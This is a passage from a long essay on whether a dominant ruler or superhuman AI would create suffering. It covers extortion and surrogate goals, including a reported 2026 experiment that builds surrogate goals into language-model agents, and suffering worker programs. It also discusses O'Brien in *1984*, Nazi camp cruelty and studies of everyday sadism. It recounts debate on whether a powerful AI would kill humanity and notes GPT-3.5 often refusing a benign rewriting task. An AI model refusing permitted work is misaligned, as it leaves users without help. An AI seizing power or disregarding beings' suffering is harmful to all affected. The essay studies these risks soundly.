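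The commenter who argued with Habryka thought that many people wrongly assume a clever enough player can find a cooperative solution. Which strategy does well depends on who else is playing, and a few belligerent players make it harder for the rest to form a peaceful coalition. The extortion example supports him. If Alice and Bob could read each other's minds perfectly, Alice might see that Bob will never pay and give up on extorting him. But Bob might equally see that Alice has committed herself to pressing the button, and pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even then. So game theory doesn't guarantee a cooperative outcome, though it doesn't predict a war either. Habryka's claim that threats are a mistake also may not hold for a ruler who wouldn't much mind the worst outcomes, because risking them may be right by his own standards.

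### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

If threats can't be prevented, it may be possible to make them harmless. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, proposes that an agent who expects threats should adopt a new and meaningless goal. For example, Bob might come to care very strongly that nobody ever makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Alice can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening torture. If Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, she makes a sphere and nobody is tortured.

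A surrogate goal doesn't protect Bob's property, since he would find the sphere so horrible that he might well hand over the star to prevent it. The goal mustn't interfere with his ordinary life, so Baumann picks an object that almost never occurs. Alice has to believe that Bob has the goal, but once he has adopted it he has every reason to keep it secret. The goal should leave threats about as profitable as before. If it makes them less profitable, threateners may punish people for adopting it by harming what those people originally cared about. If it makes them more profitable, there will be more threats. Alice might also threaten both to make the sphere and to harm what Bob originally cared about. Baumann therefore prefers a goal with no upper limit, such as one that treats bigger spheres as worse, so that a threatener who wants to make a stronger threat can make a bigger sphere.

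A surrogate goal would be hard to get right. Platinum might become cheap to mine, for example, which would change how attractive the threat is. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as another obstacle, because the two sides may not know how attractive one threat is compared with the other. People probably can't change what they care about at will, though Baumann wonders whether fury at the burning of a flag is a natural example of a surrogate goal. The idea suits AI systems better, since their designers could build the goal in from the start and a rival might be able to check that it was there.

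In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give such a goal to language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. They wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the model's user, for instance with spending 100 dollars on advertisements attacking the user's business. In a second version of each scenario, the person instead threatens to burn the same amount of money. The model was supposed to give in to this threat exactly as often as to the original one.

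Simply explaining the idea to the model worked badly. Training the model further on suitable examples worked best, and a method with three separate requests came close. In that method, the model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one. In the final request, it sees only the rewritten scenario and makes a decision, so it can't take the threat less seriously on the grounds that nobody would really get hurt. This method also had the smallest side effects. When a scenario involved burning money but no threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 per cent for the models with extra training.

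The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old, and GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results. The simplicity of the scenarios matters more than the age of the models. The model could only give in or refuse, every threat had an obvious harmless counterpart, and the experiment included no threatener who had to choose what to threaten. Oesterheld and colleagues made the two goals equally important, which leaves a threatener with no reason to prefer the harmless threat. They suggest that one could also make the agent somewhat less willing to give in to the harmful threat.

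### What abundance does to threats

Abundance probably makes this motive stronger. In the button example, Alice needed a one-in-three chance of success because pressing the button cost her 500 dollars. If it had cost her one dollar, a one-in-a-thousand chance would have been enough. Cheap energy and digital minds likewise reduce the resources needed to carry out a threat of torture, while the stars remain worth demanding.

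A single secure ruler has nobody left to threaten, and so no use for extortion. For those who mainly fear suffering of this kind, that is a point in favour of the pure case over a world of several powers. There may be exceptions. Commenters under Habryka's post suggested that civilisations too far apart to reach one another might simulate each other in order to bargain, and one commenter expected an ambitious ruler to keep competing in this way. Nobody knows whether such bargaining is possible, so it is a poor basis for estimates.

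### Suffering that nobody asked for

Sotala and Gloor discuss a form of by-product suffering that they call suffering subroutines. A subroutine is a part of a program that does a job for the rest of the program, and they worry that the workers and programs serving a superhuman AI might be capable of pain.

The argument starts from evolution. Animals seem to have evolved pain because it guides their behaviour, which suggests that pain may be the simplest way to do so. An AI designing robots to avoid damage might therefore make them feel pain too, if that was the most efficient design. People restrain themselves from causing suffering partly because they evolved to feel for each other. A lone AI would not have evolved that way and would not need anyone's cooperation.

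Workers that feel pain might not also feel happiness. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's suggestion that negative emotions prompt a specific response, as fear prompts escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. A worker in a centrally run economy has little use for friends if the AI provides whatever the job requires. The most efficient worker might be one that is often afraid and never joyful. This is a guess based on a hypothesis about human emotions, but it shows how a workforce could be miserable without anyone wanting it to be.

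The usual comparison is with factory farming. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. They also report a more hopeful argument by West, that people who tolerate cruelty are generally "not evil, just lazy". If meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from farms, the same laziness would lead people to give up factory farming, much as machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. West grants that efficiency could also increase suffering, for example through computer games whose characters can feel. A player today may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in one game, so characters that can feel could easily outnumber the players.

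### The ideal cow

Habryka generalises West's hopeful point with the example of a mindless ideal cow. Farmers keep cows that suffer because they started with an animal that evolved for other reasons, but someone designing a source of meat from scratch would have no reason to give it a mind. He thinks that an ideal admirer, too, would be so specialised in admiring that little of the machinery for suffering would be left. If some of the best designs did suffer, the ruler would need to care only a minuscule amount to choose a different one, and Habryka doubts that anyone whose mind is intact cares less than that.

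Habryka disagrees with Sotala and Gloor about what evolution implies. He thinks pain solves problems particular to animals, so a mind built for another purpose would not inherit it. Sotala and Gloor think pain may be a good solution to a problem that many minds share. Habryka's example of the cow suits his view because meat doesn't have to do anything, whereas a robot that repairs power stations around a distant star has to notice damage, learn from mistakes and care about getting the work done. Baumann adds that evolution's use of pain suggests that learning may go faster with negative signals as well as positive ones. Nobody knows whether such signals hurt. If very simple programs can suffer, any large economy could contain enormous numbers of sufferers, but if suffering requires something special, such as a particular kind of picture of oneself, there might be none.

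The argument also assumes that someone will keep improving the design until it is ideal. Factory farms exist in the long period between having an animal that works and having something better. A ruler may likewise stop at the first robot that works, especially if looking for a painless one causes delay. In an example from Sotala and Gloor, the ruler is a well-meaning AI that wants as much happiness as possible. It might accept Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses $10^{14}$ potential lives, and so send out robots that suffer because designing ones that don't would take too long.

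### When a little concern is not enough

Whether a very small concern for the robots is enough depends on how much it costs to spare them. Almost any concern is enough if a painless robot is as cheap as a suffering one, but if it is one per cent more expensive, a ruler who would give up only a billionth of his output to spare the robots will leave them as they are. One of Habryka's critics made this objection, and factory farming seems to support it. Many people who buy cheap eggs would rather the hens didn't suffer, but they care more about the price. The ruler also has to know that the robots suffer, because even a kind man wouldn't think of paying to spare them if he believed they were ordinary machines.

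Habryka does not believe that anyone cares about nobody at all, but he thinks it quite likely that some people have no concern for some others. This is a large concession, because the minds most likely to suffer as a by-product are also the easiest to exclude from concern. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI whose makers taught it to care only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like human ones, and which ignores the suffering of everything else. The critic feared an ordinary ruler who is indifferent to some group more than a sadist, because a slight push from convenience, ignorance, curiosity or taste is enough to make such a ruler choose the harmful option.

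Habryka replied that a ruler who was completely indifferent to a kind of being would probably not have any, because there would be no reason to make many copies of something the ruler didn't care about. This argument holds for pets and courtiers, but people keep hens without caring about them. The critic's own suggested reasons for making such beings were food, intelligence and nature.

Nature is the hardest case for the ideal cow. Suppose the ruler wants forests and savannahs on thousands of planets, with real animals in them. Wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, as Baumann notes, and the ruler's animals would suffer in the same ways. Optimising the design doesn't help, because a savannah where nothing goes hungry would seem fake to him. He might accept mindless replicas if he only cared about the view. Planets receive very little of their stars' light, so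 living wildlife would use only a tiny part of a rich ruler's resources, but simulated wildlife with real feelings could use much more.

### The charge of asymmetry

Another commenter accused Habryka of applying his argument only to bad things. Habryka says that a tyrant's ideal slaves or worshippers would have no inner life unless the tyrant cared about the full depth of their suffering. Yet he expects the same tyrant to fill the universe with happy people who do have inner lives. If optimisation removes the slaves' inner lives, it seems that it should remove the happy people's too.

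Habryka could reply that even dictators love some people. A king who wants applause might be satisfied with a doll that clapped, but a father who wants his daughter to be happy would not be satisfied with a doll that smiled more than she did. On this view, the good wishes are about real people and the bad ones are about an effect that people happen to produce, so optimisation removes more suffering than happiness.

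That difference is a claim about psychology, and the ideal cow can't establish it. Some people who want to dominate others may want real submission from someone who feels it, and plenty of rulers have wanted prosperous subjects mainly because it reflected well on them. Applied evenly, the argument removes happy minds as well as suffering ones wherever the ruler wants only an effect. He would keep only what he wants for its own sake, which might be a happy population, a suffering one, or hardly anybody. The argument is a reason to expect less by-product suffering than factory farming suggests, but a much weaker reason to expect a good future.

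### How far a minute kindness goes

Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI safety, had a similar disagreement in 2023 about whether a powerful AI would kill everyone. Christiano argued that an AI might well care slightly, perhaps one part in a trillion, about the wishes of weaker beings that already exist, and that sparing humanity would take so few of its resources that this could be enough. Soares doubted that an AI would have even that much kindness of the right kind. He thought it more likely to care about something that merely resembled human welfare, and to find better ways of getting it than letting humans live as they wished. A commenter under Habryka's post applied reasoning like Christiano's to dictators. He expected Putin to care slightly about ethnic Russians, and thought that even this would make them extremely wealthy, though he would not say the same of every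 world leader.

Kindness of this size protects some beings much better than others. Suppose a ruler owns a galaxy of a hundred billion stars and will devote a billionth of its resources to other people's welfare. Leaving the Sun to humanity takes only a hundred-billionth. But suppose robots run the rest of the galaxy, and building them so that they can't suffer takes an extra thousandth of its resources. That is a million times what he is willing to give, so he would protect only about one robot in a million. The resources needed to protect the workforce also grow with the economy, unlike those needed to protect the people who already exist. Even if Christiano is right about humanity's survival, that tells us very little about whether the robots would suffer.

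Soares's doubt applies to suffering as well as to survival. The ruler who fills planets with wildlife cares about animals. He may love them, admire how they hunt, and spend far more than a billionth of his wealth to keep them hunting forever.

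## Torture as an end in itself

Someone who wanted fear for its own sake would not be satisfied with robots that felt nothing, unlike a ruler who uses frightened robots only to run his power stations. The best-known character who claims to want something like this is O'Brien, an official of the ruling Party in Orwell's *1984* (1949), who explains himself while torturing a minor clerk called Winston Smith.

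### What O'Brien wants

Winston guesses that the Party tortures people to make them confess, and then that it does so to punish them. O'Brien rejects both answers and says that he wants to cure Winston. In a later session, O'Brien asks why the Party wants power. Winston suggests that it rules people for their own good, and O'Brien gives him a jolt of pain for being stupid. O'Brien then explains that the Party wants power entirely for its own sake, and adds, "The object of torture is torture. The object of power is power."

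If torture is its own object, O'Brien should be content with torture that brings him no power, but if he is after power, torture matters to him only for its connection to power. O'Brien asks Winston how one man asserts his power over another, and Winston answers that he makes him suffer. O'Brien agrees, because a man who obeys without suffering may only be doing what he wanted to do anyway.

On O'Brien's account of power, suffering is evidence that one person's will has prevailed over another's. Suppose a king orders his gardener to eat a peach, and the gardener eats it. The king can't tell whether the gardener obeyed him or just wanted the peach. If the king orders the gardener to put a hand in a fire and hold it there, and the gardener does, the king knows that his own will has prevailed. But a king who wants pain only as evidence wouldn't need it if he had better evidence, such as a machine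 that reads the gardener's mind. O'Brien's claim may therefore make torture a means of confirming power rather than an end in itself.

He also says that power "is in inflicting pain and humiliation", which suggests a closer connection. Singing the notes of a song isn't a means to singing the song, because singing the song consists of singing the notes. If power consists of hurting people, then someone who wants power for its own sake also wants to hurt people for its own sake, and no mind-reading machine could take the place of that. O'Brien never chooses between the two accounts. (The argument from evidence is not very good in any case. Winston suffers most while he is refusing to obey, so his suffering doesn't show that he has obeyed.)

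O'Brien wants to cure Winston, so that he surrenders of his own free will and believes that two and two make five instead of just saying it. But a cured Winston would obey gladly, and would no longer provide the suffering that O'Brien says is the only proof of power. O'Brien's solution is to promise that there will always be another heretic for the Party to defeat and humiliate.

O'Brien also has a gentler method available. His assistant fits two pads to Winston's temples, and after a painless flash Winston sees five fingers where there are four, for perhaps thirty seconds. If the Party only wanted to control belief, it would presumably put its best scientists to work on improving the pads. Instead, the research O'Brien boasts about aims to abolish the orgasm, and he goes back to using the dial that delivers pain.

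### Rorty's reading and Conant's reply

The American philosopher Richard Rorty, in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), took O'Brien's remark about torture literally. On his reading, the Party does not fear a revolution or need to bring Winston into line. O'Brien studied Winston for seven years to enjoy a rich and absorbing spectacle of mental pain. He makes Winston deny that two and two make four only because denying something so obvious breaks Winston's mind. If believing some truth would have broken him equally well, O'Brien would have used that instead. Rorty compared the remark to "art for art's sake" because he thought torture was the only art left to a gifted man in O'Brien's position.

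Conant, in *Freedom, Cruelty, and Truth*, objects that this makes much of the last third of the novel a mystery. O'Brien argues with Winston about the past and tries to talk him out of remembering a photograph that proved the Party had lied about three supposed traitors. He wouldn't need to do that just to break a man. Conant thinks O'Brien wants to enslave Winston's mind so that it can believe only what the Party decrees, and for that he has to destroy Winston's ability to find out the truth for himself. This fits Orwell's own statement that totalitarianism's attack on objective truth frightened him more than its atrocities.

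If Conant is right, O'Brien's torture is a means, and the Party might give it up if it had a better device for changing minds. Rorty takes the torture to be an end in itself. Conant better explains why O'Brien tries to cure Winston of his beliefs, but Rorty can more easily explain why the Party must always have new victims, since a government that only wanted obedient minds would be glad to run out of heretics. SFE's *Torture*, an entry in an encyclopedia of science fiction, describes the novel's torturers as people who inflict pain "simply because they can". That can't be the whole explanation, because most people are able to inflict pain and don't.

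O'Brien may not be telling the truth. He has deceived Winston for years, he says he helped to write the rebels' secret book, and he delivers the speech with his hand near the lever. The speech may be part of the treatment, since telling a helpless man that his pain has no purpose is a good way to make him despair.

### Four desires that look alike

Rorty's summary conflates two motives. He wrote that the Party tortures Winston for the sake of causing him pain, and so increases the pleasure of its members. Wanting someone to be in pain is different from wanting the pleasure of watching it, although both may lead to the same behaviour. Four guards might beat the same prisoner every evening for different reasons. The first wants the prisoner to suffer, even if no guard is there to see it. The second enjoys the sight and sound. The third wants the prisoner to submit and to know who is master.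 The fourth believes that the prisoner murdered a child and ought to suffer for it.

Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some circumstances. This covers the guard who wants suffering and the guard who wants justice, even if neither takes pleasure in it. It excludes a guard who only wants to dominate, and many others whose behaviour only looks sadistic. The crowd at a bullfight may enjoy watching something impressive without caring about the bull. A cat that plays with an injured bird probably doesn't know that the bird is suffering. Someone who agrees on a questionnaire that fist fights are exciting hasn't said that he wants anyone to get hurt.

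Cruelty is a wider idea, and the definition Schein (2023) proposes in *Cruelty* allows for malice, indifference, pleasure and even good intentions. She remembers a boy who pulled the wings off fireflies and threaded the insects, still alive and glowing, into a necklace for her. He wanted to please her, and glowing beads would presumably have worked as well, so if fireflies can suffer, their suffering was a by-product.

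Buhler suggests that some kinds of sadism evolved because they were useful. For example, a desire to see cheats suffer leads an animal to punish them. People can still want that suffering for its own sake, just as many want sex but not children, even though people evolved to enjoy sex because it produces children. A guard may want a murderer to suffer because that desire helped his ancestors deter cheats, even if he doesn't care about deterrence himself.

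### Three tests

In the substitute test, each guard can choose a machine that gives him every sight, sound and feeling of beating a prisoner and makes him forget, while he uses it, that nobody is there. He knows when he chooses that there will be no prisoner. The guard who enjoys the spectacle has no reason to refuse. The guard who wants suffering would refuse because the machine produces none, and the guard who wants justice would refuse because the murderer would escape the beating. The guard who wants submission would probably refuse too, but he might accept a real prisoner who gave in completely without any pain.

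A commenter under *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* asked an easier question, whether a sadist would stop if cruelty no longer felt good, but the answer can mislead. A man might give up fishing once he stopped enjoying it and still refuse to trade real fishing for a dream of it.

The secrecy test is whether the torturer would do it where nobody else could ever find out. Torture in a public square may be a warning to the crowd. Buhler mentions criminals who kidnap strangers, torture them in secret and intend to kill them soon afterwards, and he thinks that some of these crimes have no apparent motive except pure sadism. That slightly overstates the case, because although secrecy rules out a warning to the public, the torturer may still want the thrill or the feeling of total control.

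Buhler quotes a review of experiments in which people took revenge on a partner they knew they would never meet again, so they can't have been protecting themselves from that partner. When people decide how severely to punish someone, they also pay more attention to how bad the offence was than to how well the punishment would deter others, though they often mention deterrence when researchers ask for their reasons.

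The stopping test is whether the torturer would stop once he had what he said he wanted. An interrogator who gets the name he demanded and carries on seems to want something else. But he may carry on out of habit, or because he doesn't believe the answer, or because nobody has told him to stop, so this is the weakest of the tests. Another commenter under Habryka's post imagined a hatred that never stops, in which the hater gives Bob the worst pain possible and is then furious that Bob isn't in more. He might say he wants to get even with Bob, but no amount of suffering would satisfy him.

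| What the torturer wants | Accepts the experience with no victim? | Does it in secret? | Stops once he has what he says he wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the suffering itself | no | yes | no, if he claims to want something else |
| the pleasure of watching | yes | yes | no, he stops when he gets bored |
| domination | no, but may accept submission without pain | yes, if he needs no audience | yes, if submission satisfies him |
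| deserved punishment | no | yes, if he only cares that the guilty suffer | yes, once the guilty have paid |

O'Brien would surely refuse the machine, since it contains no mind for him to conquer. He is also willing to work in secret. He blames the Inquisition for creating martyrs by burning heretics in public, and he tells Winston that posterity will never hear of him. But he also says that everyone knows what is in Room 101, the Ministry's worst torture chamber, so fear of it may still keep people obedient. He means to stop torturing each prisoner once they are cured, after which the Party kills them, but he wants new prisoners to keep coming for ever. On balance, he seems to want domination and never to be satisfied with how much he has. The neglected pads are the best evidence that he wants the pain as well.

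### Hell without a god

The classic example of retribution that does nobody any good comes from Immanuel Kant's *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). An island's people decide to break up their society and scatter across the world. Kant says they must execute the last murderer in prison before they leave, although there will be no society left for the execution to protect. Kant would not let them torment the man first, and retributivists generally hold that a punishment must be proportionate to the crime.

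An eternal hell is hard to justify because a finite crime seems to deserve a finite punishment. The traditional answer, usually traced to the eleventh-century theologian Anselm of Canterbury, is that a sin against an infinite God is infinitely serious.

In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), several civilisations have built hells. They copy the minds of the dead into computers, where, as SFE puts it, the victims suffer endlessly for "their supposed sins". A politician who defends one of these hells argues that people need the fear of punishment after death to behave decently. If that is his only reason, he should accept an empty hell and some convincing fake films of it, which would frighten the living just as much. He might reply that somebody would eventually discover the trick. But if he also rejected a fake that nobody could ever detect, he would have to want the dead to suffer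 for some other reason.

The hells do badly on the other tests. Two academics have to sneak into one to bring back proof of what goes on there, so it can deter people only by rumour. The punishment is endless, so the victims never finish serving their sentences. But not everyone involved in a hell has to want suffering. The politician may sincerely want order and the believers may want justice, while a businessman in the novel makes money by housing the computers and treats the torment as a by-product.

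A harder case is the believer who wants hell to exist even if no god requires it. If he wanted hell only because God commanded it, he would lose interest on learning that there was no God. A commenter under Habryka's post doubted that this would always happen, because hell might have become part of the believer's picture of a just world. Another commenter thought that a ruler with godlike powers would find it easy to keep his belief, because he already accepts that a god may send people to hell and he would now be the god. Habryka replied to worries about zealots that very few people who knew everything would keep such important false beliefs. However, a picture of a just world isn't a belief about the facts, so learning the facts may not change it.

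Without God, though, the believer loses Anselm's argument. Sins would be offences against other people, who are finite, and he would have to explain why a finite wrong deserves endless pain. If he couldn't and still insisted on endless pain, it would be hard to believe that he cared only about what sinners deserve.

Asking the believer about a world without sinners also helps. A retributivist wants people to suffer if they are guilty, so a world in which nobody is guilty gives him everything he wants, just as a world without illness should satisfy a doctor. Somebody who was disappointed to find hell empty would want something else. The commenter who raised the case of the believer noticed the same ambiguity in people who hate a whole group. Their ideal world might not contain the group, or it might seem more correct to them that the group exists and is in pain.

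Christian theologians held that the saints in heaven can see the damned, so they had to ask whether the saints enjoy the suffering for its own sake. Thomas Aquinas concluded that the saints rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, and take pleasure in the suffering only because it accompanies these.

### Whether anyone can want suffering for its own sake

Aquinas also held, in the *Summa Theologiae*, that people only want what they see as good in some way, though they may be badly wrong about what is good. A thief, for instance, sees something good in having the money and steals to get it. If Aquinas is right, the guard who wants the prisoner to suffer must see something good in the suffering, and one might suspect that he really wants that good rather than the suffering itself.

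Elizabeth Anscombe defended a version of the view in *Intention* (1957). If someone says he wants a saucer of mud, but doesn't want it for anything and can't say what is attractive about it, other people won't understand what he means by wanting it. If he explains that he likes the smell, they will. Anscombe thought that even Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil, be thou my good", could explain what he wants in this way. If he despises goodness as slavish, the good of choosing evil is that he keeps his freedom.

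In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant denied that human beings have a diabolical will, one that takes opposition to the moral law as its motive. People do wrong, he thought, because they put their own wishes ahead of their duty. Those wishes can include a longing to hear someone scream, felt without caring whether it is wrong. Kant knew that people enjoy one another's misfortunes, and he counted the most extreme form of that joy among the "diabolical vices". His argument rules out only doing evil because it is evil, which is a much rarer motive than wanting to hurt someone.

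Michael Stocker, in *Desiring the Bad* (1979), argued that what people want often differs from what they think is good. A man in despair may see what would be good and feel no desire for it. People who are furious, jealous or humiliated often want to harm someone. The harm itself attracts them, and they need not believe that any good will come of it. A follower of Aquinas can answer that a jealous man sees something good in getting even, or in the relief he expects. That may well be true, but if the follower can find some good in every possible wish, the theory no longer rules any wish out.

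David Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), complained that Anscombe had produced "a rather sappy Satan", who can love evil only by first deciding that it is good. Velleman argues that wanting something means regarding it as a thing to bring about, which a person can do without judging that it would be good. For example, someone in a rage at himself may smash his own plates because it is a bad thing to do.

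Torture could be an end in itself whichever side of this dispute is right, since people can value something for its own sake and also think it good, as they do with friendship. If Aquinas and Anscombe are right, the torturer only has to find something attractive in suffering, which may not be difficult. One of Habryka's critics expected people who enjoy torture to see "beauty, depth, and richness" in it and to explore new forms of cruelty as others explore new forms of art. The dispute matters more to anyone who hopes to argue a torturer out of it, because a torturer who thinks suffering is good could discover that he was mistaken, while one of Stocker's furious people might agree that it is bad and want it anyway.

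### Useless cruelty in the Nazi camps

Three writers who thought about real torturers found a great deal of cruelty with no obvious use. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the philosopher Hannah Arendt pointed out that the Nazi camps made little sense as a way to win the war. Germany was short of trains and building materials, yet its government used them to move millions of people around Europe and kill them. The SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, did hire out prisoners to industrial firms, but profit and military advantage can't explain the whole system.

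Arendt thought the Nazi camps only seemed useless, and that their purpose was total domination rather than suffering for its own sake. In her account, they took away a prisoner's legal rights, then made moral choices impossible for him, and finally destroyed whatever made him different from anyone else, until he did nothing but react. Her explanation, like O'Brien's speech, comes back to power, and it concerns the regime more than the individual guard. She thought the beatings in the early camps, under the brownshirts of the SA, often came from deep hatred and resentment, and that the SS later replaced those beatings with a cold and systematic process. If she was right, the worst of the killing didn't depend on guards who enjoyed it.

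Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, titled a chapter of *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) "Useless Violence". In one of his examples, the guards put two women in their nineties on the train to Auschwitz, although it would have been simpler to leave them to die in the infirmary. In another, the camp gave new prisoners soup but no spoons, so they had to lap it up like dogs. After the liberation, people found tens of thousands of spoons in the stores, so thrift was not the reason.

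The journalist Gitta Sereny asked Franz Stangl, who had commanded the extermination camp at Treblinka, why he humiliated prisoners he was going to kill anyway. Stangl answered that it conditioned the men who had to do the killing and made it possible for them to do it. Levi concluded that the murderer degraded his victims so that he would feel less guilt, and he called this the only usefulness of useless violence. If Stangl was right, the cruelty was a means, and machines that needed no conditioning would make it pointless. But Stangl was in prison for mass murder when he said this and had good reason to prefer a practical explanation. His explanation also accounts for the missing spoons better than it accounts for a guard who invented humiliations of his own.

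The Gestapo arrested the essayist Jean Améry in Brussels in 1943 for distributing leaflets. At the fort of Breendonk, SS men bound his wrists behind his back and hung him by them from a hook until his shoulders came out of their sockets. In *At the Mind's Limits* (1966), he argued that torture was the essence of the Third Reich, not an accidental feature of it. He didn't deny that the men wanted names and addresses from him, but he thought they tortured above all because they were torturers, and that they were more devoted to torture itself than to its use as a tool.

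Améry did not think his torturers were sadists in the sexual sense. He remembered their faces as tense with concentration rather than swollen with pleasure, and he believed they wanted complete sovereignty over another human being, including the power to reduce him to a screaming body. His testimony is good evidence that men who torture for a practical purpose can also want something beyond it, but weaker evidence about what that something is. He could tell that his torturers wanted more than answers, but he could hardly have found out whether power that caused no pain would have satisfied them.

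## How many people want others to suffer

Accounts like Améry's are good evidence that some torturers want more than information, but they can't show how common such people are, and Habryka's argument depends on them being rare. Psychologists have looked for milder versions of the same desire in ordinary people, mostly university students.

### Experiments with bugs and noise

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) offered psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. Students who chose to kill bugs got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop the bugs into the grinder and force down the lid. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs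 away from the blades.

Of the 71 students, 19 chose to kill bugs and another 19 chose to help. All of them had filled in a sadism questionnaire, with items such as "Hurting people is exciting", and the bug killers had the highest average score. Among students with high scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who didn't, but there was no such difference among students with low scores.

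This is fairly weak evidence. For each extra point on the sadism scale, the estimated odds of a more sadistic choice rose by a factor of 3.4, but the margin of error ran from 1.09 to 10.76. The result was not statistically significant without adjustment for gender and fear of bugs. The researchers also deliberately left out pleasant jobs because nearly everybody would have chosen one, so some students may have chosen to grind up pill bugs just to avoid cleaning a toilet. The result therefore doesn't show that a quarter of students are cruel.

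In their second experiment, another 71 students played a game of reaction speed against an opponent who didn't exist. In each round, both players chose how loud a blast of noise they would give the other if they won. The opponent always chose zero, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. Among the 32 students who only had to press a key to give a blast, sadism scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the strength of the blasts (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Scores for psychopathy, a mixture of callousness and impulsiveness, had a slightly higher correlation of 0.62.

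The other 39 students had to count letters in a page of nonsense text each time they wanted to give a blast. Sadism had a correlation of 0.40 with how often they did this, compared with 0.22 for psychopathy and about zero for narcissism and for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people. Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. This would matter because someone who gives up time to hurt a stranger for no reward seems to want the hurting itself. But when they tested all the traits together, the effect of sadism was only marginally significant ($p = 0.08$), so the data don't fully support their conclusion.

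*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight larger studies with 2,255 participants in total. More sadistic people were more aggressive and enjoyed the aggression more while it lasted, but afterwards their mood worsened more than other people's did. If this was because they regretted it, a ruler like them might eventually give up cruelty, but he might want to start again if it was because the fun was over.

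Cruelty may also become more enjoyable with practice. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review of research, describes another bug-grinding study, in which experimenters told some participants to start by grinding one bug and others to start with five. The mood of those who started with five improved relative to that of those who started with one. The review suggests that repeated antisocial behaviour may dull people's reactions and eventually lead them to enjoy hurting others. If so, the number of sadists is not fixed, and a ruler with unlimited victims and a very long life could get more practice at cruelty than anyone in history.

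Later studies of everyday sadism have used other methods, and they give some support to the general idea without repeating the original experiments. *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* describes a task that offered people points for approaching unpleasant images. Those with high sadism scores approached the images for fewer points, even after the researchers controlled for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. But willingness to look at unpleasant images is very different from willingness to hurt someone.

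Sadism questionnaires may not always measure a desire for suffering. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* describes a study in which people read short stories about somebody causing emotional harm. Their scores for everyday sadism correlated at 0.37 with willingness to cause similar harm, but only at 0.13 with feeling good about it. For stories about harm in general, the figures were 0.44 and 0.22. Some high scorers may simply not mind hurting people, which has different consequences from wanting them to suffer.

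Some people with that taste may not need victims. In *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* (2018), Greitemeyer, Weiß and Heuberger showed people trailers for three games and found that everyday sadists were specifically attracted to the violent one. In a second study, people with higher sadism scores reported a better mood after playing a violent game. Nobody gets hurt in such a game, so a tyrant with similar tastes might be content with victims that felt nothing. But the researchers didn't offer anyone a choice between a real victim and a pretend one, so the players might still have preferred a real one.

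### What a questionnaire can show

*Sadism and Personality Disorders* puts everyday sadism at about 7 per cent in student samples and sexual sadism at 2 to 5 per cent. Adding these figures together would be a mistake. *Psychopathy and Sadism*, another review, reports that researchers still disagree about whether everyday and sexual sadism are degrees of the same thing. Some sexual sadists also want only consenting partners.

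Any percentage of this kind depends on which statements the researchers ask people to rate and how high a score they require. Buhler considers "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment" a good sign of real sadism, but objects to "I have humiliated others to keep them in line", because a person may do that without caring whether anyone suffers. Even the first statement doesn't specify how often or how badly the person hurt anyone, so a woman who once pinched her little brother for fun could truthfully agree with it.

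The experiments were short and involved mild harm. They are evidence that ordinary people differ in how much they enjoy hurting others, and that some do it without provocation. They don't show whether anyone would still want to hurt others after a thousand years, or would want a thousand times as many victims if each one took a thousandth of the resources.

Small experiments can also miss the most dangerous people. If one person in a thousand seriously wanted to torture others, a sample of 71 students would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including even one. Criminal cases are better evidence that such people exist. One commenter under Habryka's post pointed to people who blackmail children over the internet into hurting themselves, and who tell each other how much they enjoy it. Habryka thought a closer look would probably reveal other motives, but the commenter had already looked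 and disagreed. Even if the commenter is right, we can't infer from such crimes how common the motive is among people who never commit them.

### The myth of pure evil

Habryka distrusts stories about sadists because people like to believe that their enemies are monsters. He compares the worst of these stories to true crime podcasts, and says that when he looks into reports of powerful people who love torture, he can almost always trace them to propaganda.

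The psychologist Roy Baumeister made a similar argument in *Evil* (1997). He used the phrase "the myth of pure evil" for the belief that wrongdoers are outsiders who hurt innocent people for the pleasure of it. In his view, most wrongdoers want money or power, are defending wounded pride, or believe they are serving a good cause. He accepted that some people enjoy cruelty, but thought they were a small minority.

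In a 1990 study, Baumeister and two colleagues asked people to write about a time somebody had made them angry and a time they had made somebody else angry. When writing as the victim, people tended to describe the other person's behaviour as senseless or gratuitous, but when writing as the offender they tended to give understandable reasons for what they had done. The same people wrote both kinds of story, so the difference can't be due to victims and offenders having different personalities. Victims may see more malice than there was, though offenders also have an obvious reason to overlook their own.

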